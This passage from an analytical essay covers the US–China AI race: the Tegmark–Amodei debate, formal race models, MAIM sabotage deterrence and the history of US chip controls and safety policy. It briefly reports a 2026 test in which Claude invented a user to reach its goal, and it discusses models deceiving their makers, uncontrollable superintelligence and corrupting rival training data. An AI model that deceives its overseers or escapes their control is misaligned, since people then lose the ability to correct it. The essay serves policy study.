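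Some readers doubted that "tool AI" was a useful category. One complained that Tegmark had defined it as controllable, so his advice amounted to "build AI safely". Another warned that someone could ask a sufficiently capable assistant to write the code for an uncontrollable AI. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants of that kind. Such a ban would sacrifice more now than in 2024, because AI systems now help to build their successors, and a strict standard would probably cover some of the industry's most valuable products.

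### If the rival does not hold back

Tegmark expects each country to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as countries did for drugs. The United States and China would then harmonize their rules and jointly force everyone else to follow. But a bad drug mostly harms patients in the country that approves it, while an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger everyone, so American standards would not protect Americans from a system built in China.

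If the United States holds back and China doesn't, holding back is a serious mistake only if Tegmark is wrong about control. If nobody can control superintelligence, an American one would have been just as deadly as a Chinese one. If China can control it, China gains the dominance that Amodei fears. Tegmark can add that Chinese leaders don't want to be overthrown by a machine any more than American leaders do. But this would deter them only if they believed in the danger, and a government that gave itself a 70% chance of keeping control might go ahead.

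Amodei accepts this kind of reasoning for biological weapons. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but sees some hope of agreement on this danger because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". Agreement on superintelligence is harder because a government could gain a great deal from a superintelligence that obeyed it, whereas it gains nothing when terrorists obtain a virus.

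A commenter suggested that Amodei might think permanent dictatorship much more likely than loss of control. Tegmark answered that it would still be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He added that both countries could keep developing tool AI while nuclear weapons deterred them from attacking each other. Amodei is not sure that deterrence would last. He worries that powerful AI could find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A system that did only this, on command, might well count as tool AI, so Tegmark's standards would not necessarily prevent it.

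Much of the entente strategy is compatible with Tegmark's argument. Someone who thinks the race is suicidal can still want to keep chips from China, because having fewer chips slows progress towards a machine nobody can control. Tegmark mainly objects to "scaling quickly", which he calls code for racing to build AGI. By 2026 Amodei had moved slightly towards Tegmark's position, proposing a "slight moderation" in the pace, but he still wanted democracies to go fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies".

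### Could a short lead bring an agreement?

The original plan relied on a lead to bring adversaries round to a deal, but a short lead is poorly suited to this. A rival can wait out a lead it thinks is temporary, but if it thinks the lead is about to become permanent, it may do something desperate first, such as attacking the factories in Taiwan that make the coalition's chips. Amodei warns that disagreement about whether nuclear deterrence still works could be destabilizing, and a coalition that openly sought military superiority would encourage that disagreement.

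The rival would also have to trust the coalition to keep sharing AI's benefits, because nothing in the plan would oblige the coalition to do so once the rival had given up competing. Similar distrust helped defeat the Baruch Plan, even though the United States then had the only atomic bombs.

A more modest offer might have a better chance. A country that expects to lose has good reason to accept limits on the most dangerous systems if they also bind the leader and inspectors can check them. The leader is also likely to discover the dangers first, and could show them to its rival. A reader of *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, asked how Amodei could find evidence that would cause China to stop. Proof that the leader's best model had tried to deceive its makers would be a strong candidate. But the leader would have to reveal an embarrassing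 failure and accept limits on itself, and the entente strategy requires neither. By January 2026 Amodei could see no way to convince authoritarian countries to stop, given how valuable AI is and how hard a ban would be to enforce.

### Two camps

A year after his reply to Amodei, Tegmark argued that this disagreement had divided the whole field. His *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025) puts people who would "race to superintelligence safely" in Camp A and people who would not race in Camp B. Members of both camps had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but a second statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute, separated them. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the second statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.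 Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did.

Tegmark also says that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to prefer binding law. Amodei doesn't quite fit this division, since he wrote a few months later that "the only solution is legislation" for the risk of AI escaping control. But the laws he had supported by then mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, while Tegmark wants companies to prove that a system is safe before they build it.

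Tegmark's post annoyed some of the people it described. One commenter, whose position fits neither camp, wanted governments to attempt global coordination and developers to prepare for a rushed world in case it failed, and thought that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Another, who seemed to work at OpenAI, refused to sign the new statement, arguing that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is and that a ban would drive the work into secrecy. A separate post, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, called the division "counterproductive" and proposed a different one. Another reader saw confused people in a complex field who might still change their minds, rather than opposing groups.

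Others accepted the division. One defender thought that Tegmark's post and the new statement were breaking up an alliance that had lumped people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, with people who don't. Someone who shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded "with dismay" that Camp A had most of the movement's money and influence, and no longer really identified with the movement.

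At least one commenter had once believed in building superintelligence "before someone evil" did, but switched sides after learning how hard alignment is, not because of a new opinion of China. This commenter expected Camp B to fail, though, and was still looking for ways to stop Camp A from killing everyone.

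## Whether being ahead buys safety

An especially good argument for racing is that a careful developer can slow down without being overtaken only if its rivals are well behind. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of a year or two for this reason, and Amodei had adopted a similar view by 2026. Researchers have been building mathematical models of the problem since at least 2013. These models help researchers work out the conditions under which a lead would make AI safer, though they can't establish how dangerous AI is.

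### A lead in the simplest model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

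A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care which of them wins, and if *e* is 1, each considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds to the danger. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

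*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is at its maximum, and µ, which measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, is 1. Each team then chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. A larger µ lowers the risk because cutting corners then matters less.

The case for a lead fits best when the teams can all see one another's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. This is worth doing if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is what it gets by letting the leader win. So the most careful the leader can be without tempting its rival is

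*s* = Δ/*e*

up to a maximum of 1. This is more or less Aschenbrenner's argument in one line, since a leader that is twice as far ahead can be twice as careful. But the lead has to be very large. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Hostility also uses up the lead. If chip controls increased a country's lead by half but also increased enmity by half, the country could be no more careful than before.

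The chance of disaster for two teams, with µ at 1, depends on what they know:

| What each team knows | Formula for the chance of disaster | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 67% | 42% |

The last formula applies only when µ is no greater than *e*, so the 42% comes from a longer version. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race was safest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Teams that can see they are close together skimp on safety to get ahead, and a team that knows only that it is weak takes more risk to try to win. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then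 less likely to win a crowded race.

### The dangerous laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two countries that learn about a technology over time, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a country can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version improves a country's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

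In this model, a bigger lead sometimes reduces the danger and sometimes increases it. A laggard with hardly any chance of winning waits, so a very large lead is fairly safe. But if enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology might still win, it gambles, and the leader may hurry to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, total risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better. With moderate enmity or a weaker laggard, the laggard instead waits while it is behind, and the danger rises when the two draw level.

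Export controls could therefore reduce the risk if they force a rival out of the race, or increase it if they leave the rival desperate but still competing. A government would need to know which effect its controls were having.

Safety research can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, there is a stable outcome in which neither country uses its most powerful version if each attempt carries slightly more than a 20% chance of disaster. Below about 17%, both countries always use theirs. Reducing the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements help, but a country that used its lead for a few months of alignment research might learn just enough to deploy a system it shouldn't.

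There is a little evidence that people take fewer risks when they are ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and tended to take fewer when they were ahead. However, the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, after both of their preregistered hypotheses had failed. The effect of being ahead was also statistically fragile, and the game did not capture the danger that a reckless AI developer poses to everyone, because unsafe players risked only their own winnings.

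### Will the leader slow down?

*Racing to the Precipice* has each team choose its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two companies change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the best AI is ahead of it. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. What happens depends on λ, roughly the rate at which racing causes disasters:

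- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race.
- If λ is between that and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is higher still, unconditional racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety is.

When the companies keep pace with safety, a leader that is slightly too far ahead of it stops and lets its rival catch up, so it uses up its lead by being cautious. If it expects the rival to race whatever happens, it may not stop at all. In one example in the middle range, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing on is worth 0.3448, so it races on for a gain of only about 1.5%. A leader that is very far ahead of safety never stops, even though that is when everyone else would most want it to, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

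Fudenberg and Koh also found that companies are less likely to hold back if they can hide their best models from each other for a while. The earlier finding that ignorance is safest, from *Racing to the Precipice*, assumes that teams can't react to one another, so seeing a close rival only frightens them. Real companies can react, which may deter their rivals from speeding up, so openness is probably the better policy if they are trying to slow down together.

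A leader may also be willing to pause alone. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only a winner that raced can cause a catastrophe, and one possible outcome is "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing. Suppose the race is winner-takes-all and fairly predictable, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both countries raced. By the paper's formulas, pausing lowers its chance of winning to about 67% and the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5%. The leader prefers to pause once it considers a catastrophe about as bad as victory is good. This is good evidence for the claim that a lead improves safety, provided the leader is that far ahead and will accept losing a third of the time.

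The argument also assumes that the leader is one actor, but the American lead belongs to several competing companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies going from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If they race, in the model, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting the computing power each spends on making AI more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so these numbers are not forecasts. The more useful result is that when only one company slows down, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit.

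If this is right, the United States could be a year ahead of China and still have no time for safety, because its companies would use up the year racing each other. Aschenbrenner's single national project would solve this problem. A law binding every American company might solve it too, without putting one group in charge.

### Two kinds of dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have in mind the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In both tables below, the first number in each pair is the home country's payoff and the second is the rival's.

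| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Home country holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Home country races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries race and end up with 2 each, although they could have had 3.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does:

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
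|---|---|---|
| **Home country holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Home country races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country that expects its rival to hold back now gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it still races. Both mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore stable. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, an agreement would still make sense even if inspectors missed a lot.

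But the numbers are invented. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50% sure its rival would hold back. If it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, and no amount of trust would help without some penalty for cheating.

A more pessimistic paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), argues that fear of catastrophe can't change whether players wait or deploy. A catastrophe would hurt everyone equally, so it enters each player's payoffs in the same way and cancels out of the decision. This follows only if a player's own choice doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe. If a careful winner is less likely to cause one, as in most of the other models, the danger doesn't cancel out and players have a selfish reason to take care.

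### Does racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* derives the trust dilemma from two assumptions in the usual case for racing. One is that the first country with superintelligence could overpower every other military, including those of nuclear powers. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

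One argument against relying on a lead for safety is that a lead big enough to allow time for caution may also be big enough to start a war. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres before the AI project is finished. The rival might not attack if it doesn't understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing, and the leader has no reason to race either. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but data centres and power plants are hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it thinks it can still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

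A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in what AI can do. Such a leap would also make the AI harder to control, because safety researchers would have the least time to adapt their methods. If the leader did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

This is a strong reply to someone who wants total dominance and expects the rival to wait for it. It is less convincing as proof that the countries are in a trust dilemma, where a country must prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. The paper bases this preference largely on the assumption that governments mainly want to survive. A government that also wants to spread democracy, as Amodei's coalition would, might value victory much more.

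The paper also includes an example that fits badly with its table. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The paper accepts that a government concerned with survival would go ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the 20% below 10%, so the United States would need to be more than 90% sure of China's restraint, compared with only 11% in the table. The example leaves out war and domestic coups, so 90% is probably too strict, but the gap shows how much the required confidence depends on numbers that someone has to make up.

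Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024. As Gan points out, companies use the same chips to serve customers, build stronger models and do safety research. An inspector could count every chip in a building and still not know what they were being used for.

A race for total dominance may well defeat itself by provoking a rival to attack, but a modest lead might not, since it would give the rival less reason to do so. However, advocates justify racing by the enormous power the winner would gain, and they also need the rival not to be alarmed by that power.

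### Threatening to sabotage the winner

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from the same fear of attack and treat it as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect countries to threaten to disable any project that comes close to dominance, and so to deter one another from seeking it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

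A rival has reason to stop such a project because the builder could either lose control of its AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or the model. It could then attack the cooling or power supply with computer viruses and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat of sabotage is already the default, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the rival could sabotage it during construction.

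"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments stabilise the standoff by agreeing on how sabotage would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. It also recommends that countries agree not to fortify their projects, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. This is close to the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the labs. He thinks security protects the lead, whereas the paper argues that trying to secure a project against a superpower would slow it down and invite an attack.

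A country that relies on MAIM has to act before an attack, on a guess about what its rival is building, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so there may be no single point at which a project becomes threatening enough to sabotage. If the country waits too long, its rival may have already copied the finished model elsewhere.

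Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage could escalate into a wider war, that it only slows a project down, and that the standoff becomes unstable if countries harden their data centres. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts the fear that would motivate sabotage. He expects nuclear powers to find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a rival has less reason to sabotage an AI project. But Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who wrongly feared a first strike could still be quick to attack in a crisis.

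Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium because armed forces want dangerous AI capabilities and nobody could verify that they had given them up. But their own plan also works much better with inspections, which would keep countries from bombing a harmless chatbot service by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives countries the leverage to demand inspections. It might, though a threatened government might prefer to hide its AI work.

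If MAIM works, nobody gets a large enough lead to use for safety work, and any extra time for safety comes from holding everyone back. Hendrycks and colleagues badly want that time because they think that if anyone starts fully automated AI research at full speed, "losing control is highly likely and the default". They still want the United States to compete in chips, drones and the wider economy. But they treat AI as a matter of national security throughout and argue against racing to superintelligence, so a national security view doesn't always lead to a race.

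### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that a country or company is a single decision-maker with clear goals. *The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy* make much the same assumption about governments. But a president may worry more about an election in November than about the balance of power in ten years, and a chief executive has to keep investors happy.

Most of the models also assume that caution works, and that everyone knows how well. Nobody has measured this, so Aschenbrenner's six months could reduce the danger a great deal or hardly at all. Gan calls the reduction in danger from one more month of delay "the value of a month". It is large in his main scenario, but he calculates it from assumptions about the total risk and how fast safety researchers learn. Under other assumptions it is negative. If most of the danger comes from having today's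 AI in use, rather than from training stronger systems, and researchers aren't learning fast enough, delay just leaves people exposed for longer.

Enmity, *e*, is just as uncertain. In the earlier decision rule, the value of a rival's safe victory, *v*, is 1 − *e*. No one has established how bad American or Chinese leaders think losing would be compared with a catastrophe, and the leaders may not know themselves. The length of the American lead is also disputed.

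Finally, a race in most of these models ends when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. A leader could then spend its whole lead on safety, build a system that works perfectly, and still face a careless rival a year later. It would have to stop the rival by force or offer it something. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, trading away part of its lead. Such a deal can sometimes hold without an enforcer, depending partly on how far ahead the leader is.

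## How Washington took up the race and what happened to the safety demands

Two groups convinced Washington that the United States was in an AI race with China. The first worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Its members wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, and most also wanted American companies to test their models and guard them better. Members of the second group ran technology companies or invested in them. They wanted government contracts, new data centres and fewer rules, and many thought the talk of extinction was nonsense. Officials could easily agree with both groups because both talked about beating China.

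The story of an AI race was popular well before ChatGPT. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence experts took it as a challenge. CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of describing AI. Competition came up more often than killer robots, mass unemployment or an economic gold rush.

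### The road to the chip controls

Congress had created the National Security Commission on AI to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. In 2021 the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China. It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found 696 references to China in one of its reports. When they labelled passages by theme, militarization made up about 11% of the labels and regulation 3%, compared with under 2% and 20% in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

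In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed export controls that limited sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer, citing an investigation by WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked at the commission, and who went on to run RAND. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers.

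Some of the money also came from people worried about extinction. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had given OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this. Transformer's account is a little more credible because it is not especially flattering to the foundation.

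Plenty of officials wanted the chip controls for ordinary military reasons, so this network does not show that fear of superintelligence produced them. A month before the controls, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips and other key technologies, an argument that did not depend on AGI. Theories about AGI became more important after ChatGPT's release, when senior officials took up the ideas that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. By January 2025, Axios reporters were saying that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China.

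Supporters of the controls didn't have to believe in an arms race, either. CSET's *Mainframes* warned that the arms race story "obscures more than it reveals" about which uses of AI deserve priority, though it still regarded American leadership in some areas of AI as an important goal.

### Why safety advocates talked about China

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, criticized this habit but thought that presenting AI as an existential contest with China was essentially the only effective way to win bipartisan support for spending government resources on it.

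Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that getting one government to act is easier than starting a negotiation among many, and that some measures a government takes for selfish reasons protect everyone. If the United States makes AI companies prevent their models from helping with biological weapons, or makes laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, people in other countries are safer too. They cite germ warfare as a precedent, because states dismantled their own programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Safety advocates could reasonably hope to repeat this, which gave them a better reason than convenience to talk about China.

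They did get several things they wanted besides the chip controls. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report how they trained them and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department opened an AI Safety Institute to test models. The leading companies also promised the White House that they would invest in protecting their model weights, though they could not be fined for breaking that promise.

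Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that drug and aircraft companies follow similar reporting rules without anyone declaring an emergency. But Congress had passed no such law for AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The advocates therefore got a reporting rule on national security grounds that they had not won through ordinary politics, but the next president could cancel it by signing an order.

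### The companies' version

OpenAI was using the China argument by 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". This is one official's impression of one campaign, but the claim was well suited to getting the money Altman was asking for.

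Other companies used China to argue against regulation. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a military supplier with a financial interest in the race, told members of Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. After President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

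People could support the race without believing that AI could escape human control. The investor Marc Andreessen rejected that idea and wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance. He completely replaced one danger with another, but he was trying to defeat the people who feared extinction rather than borrow their authority.

The two sides fought in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI also opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened it, including the removal of a new state regulator, and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated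 objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so the China argument may not have been decisive.

In March 2025 the new administration was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for every policy it proposed, from faster construction of data centres to more government use of AI. Anthropic also invoked China, but to argue for tighter chip controls and government testing of powerful models. In January its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a Wall Street Journal article called "Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage" with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump. Anthropic asked for more safety measures than OpenAI did, but it does not sell chips, so tighter controls would mostly cost other companies money.

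The companies then turned to elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta, which had also backed the American Edge Project, set up two funds of its own. Costigan's *Why Do We Need AGI?* describes the project as a group that fights technology regulation by pointing to China. The group's affiliated foundation can pay for advertisements without naming all its donors.

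### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, soon said that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

The Republican platform had promised the previous July to repeal the order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal. Competition with China became a better justification after the decision. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz making the broader case against regulation that spring. He said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

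In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Three days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Rendall and colleagues cite a report that the new administration's policy meant dismissing most federal employees who worked on AI, including those working on safety.

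The new names show that "safety" had become an embarrassing word, but they are weak evidence that the institutes' work changed. Both kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the renamed British institute ran the 2026 test in which Claude invented a user to achieve its goal. Losing staff and the reporting rule did more damage than the renaming, because testing requires people and information.

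The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring the United States in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The administration planned to remove regulations, speed up the construction of data centres, discourage states from passing AI laws, and buy more AI, especially for the military. The plan also kept some measures that safety advocates had asked for, including research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government testing of models for national security risks, and screening of DNA orders. Nearly all of these safety measures addressed dangers familiar to security officials, and they required little of the AI companies.

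### Winning as exporting

Biden's officials had treated chips as a chokepoint. If AGI would give its first owner lasting dominance, it made sense to slow China down, even at a cost to American chipmakers. Several of Trump's advisers didn't believe the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Without AGI as a finish line, the administration judged who was winning by market share. Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", from chips to software. He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Nvidia, which would sell the chips, called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

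People who all said they wanted to beat China disagreed about whether to sell it advanced chips. Anthropic and many former Biden officials thought sales would give away the main American advantage. Nvidia, Sacks and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft thought tighter controls would lose the market. Sacks' argument has some merit, since Amodei himself expects China to make its own chips eventually, and controls give it more reason to hurry. But the argument works only if a few years' delay doesn't matter much, and people who expect superintelligence soon think it does.

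The administration went back and forth on selling AI chips to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. Its willingness to allow these sales for a share of the revenue suggests that the administration did not believe the chips could decide who ruled the world.

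The export strategy had mixed results even by its own measure. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reported on a poll in which people in important allied countries increasingly saw China as the world's leader in AI.

### Which demands survived

The table follows the main safety demands up to mid-2026, before the White House accord of that September.

| Demand | Biden, 2022–24 | January–June 2025 | July 2025 to mid-2026 |
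|---|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China | Adopted | Kept, and briefly tightened | Weakened by approved sales |
| Make developers report training and test results | Adopted by executive order | Dropped | Not restored nationally; California and New York passed disclosure laws |
| Government testing of models | Adopted, but voluntary | Kept, with fewer staff and a new name | Kept for national security risks, still voluntary |
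| Protect model weights | Company promises, then export limits on weights | Export limits dropped | Encouraged, not required |
| Require safety tests before release | Not adopted; California's bill vetoed | Not adopted | Under debate |
| Let states pass safety laws | Allowed | Threatened by a proposed ten-year ban | Ban defeated in the Senate, but opposed by the White House |
| Seek shared limits with China | One round of formal talks | Dropped | New talks under consideration |

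The measures that survived best were those people could support even if they had never worried about losing control of AI. Officials kept a version of the chip controls and the testing for weapons risks. They dropped the requirement that companies tell the government what they had built, which was the most useful demand for noticing that a system had become dangerous.

By the standard set out earlier, this is fairly good evidence of co-optation, because the racing parts of the package outlasted the safety parts. However, the officials who dropped the safety parts had never accepted the extinction warning, and had won an election against the people who had. More accurately, safety advocates helped make competition with China the main way of talking about AI in Washington, and their opponents then found that framing just as useful. The advocates also objected, at least about chips, and Anthropic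 kept arguing for the controls after the White House had turned against them.

The clearest case of someone using the language of AI safety to argue for American leadership came in spring 2026. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. Yet the Wall Street Journal reported at about the same time that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

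### Does a race lower the standard of safety?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute accuse AI safety organizations as well as companies of weakening safety standards. They argue that both have used an alleged arms race and "speculative" existential risks to replace the strict standards of safety engineering with vague ones of their own.

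Engineers in older fields start by asking how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish risk tolerance, how much risk a society will put up with, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone has to act. They take the idea from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should never expose people to a yearly risk of death above about 100 in a million, roughly the risk they accept in daily life. He thought experts should estimate the risk and elected governments should decide, after public debate, whether to accept it.

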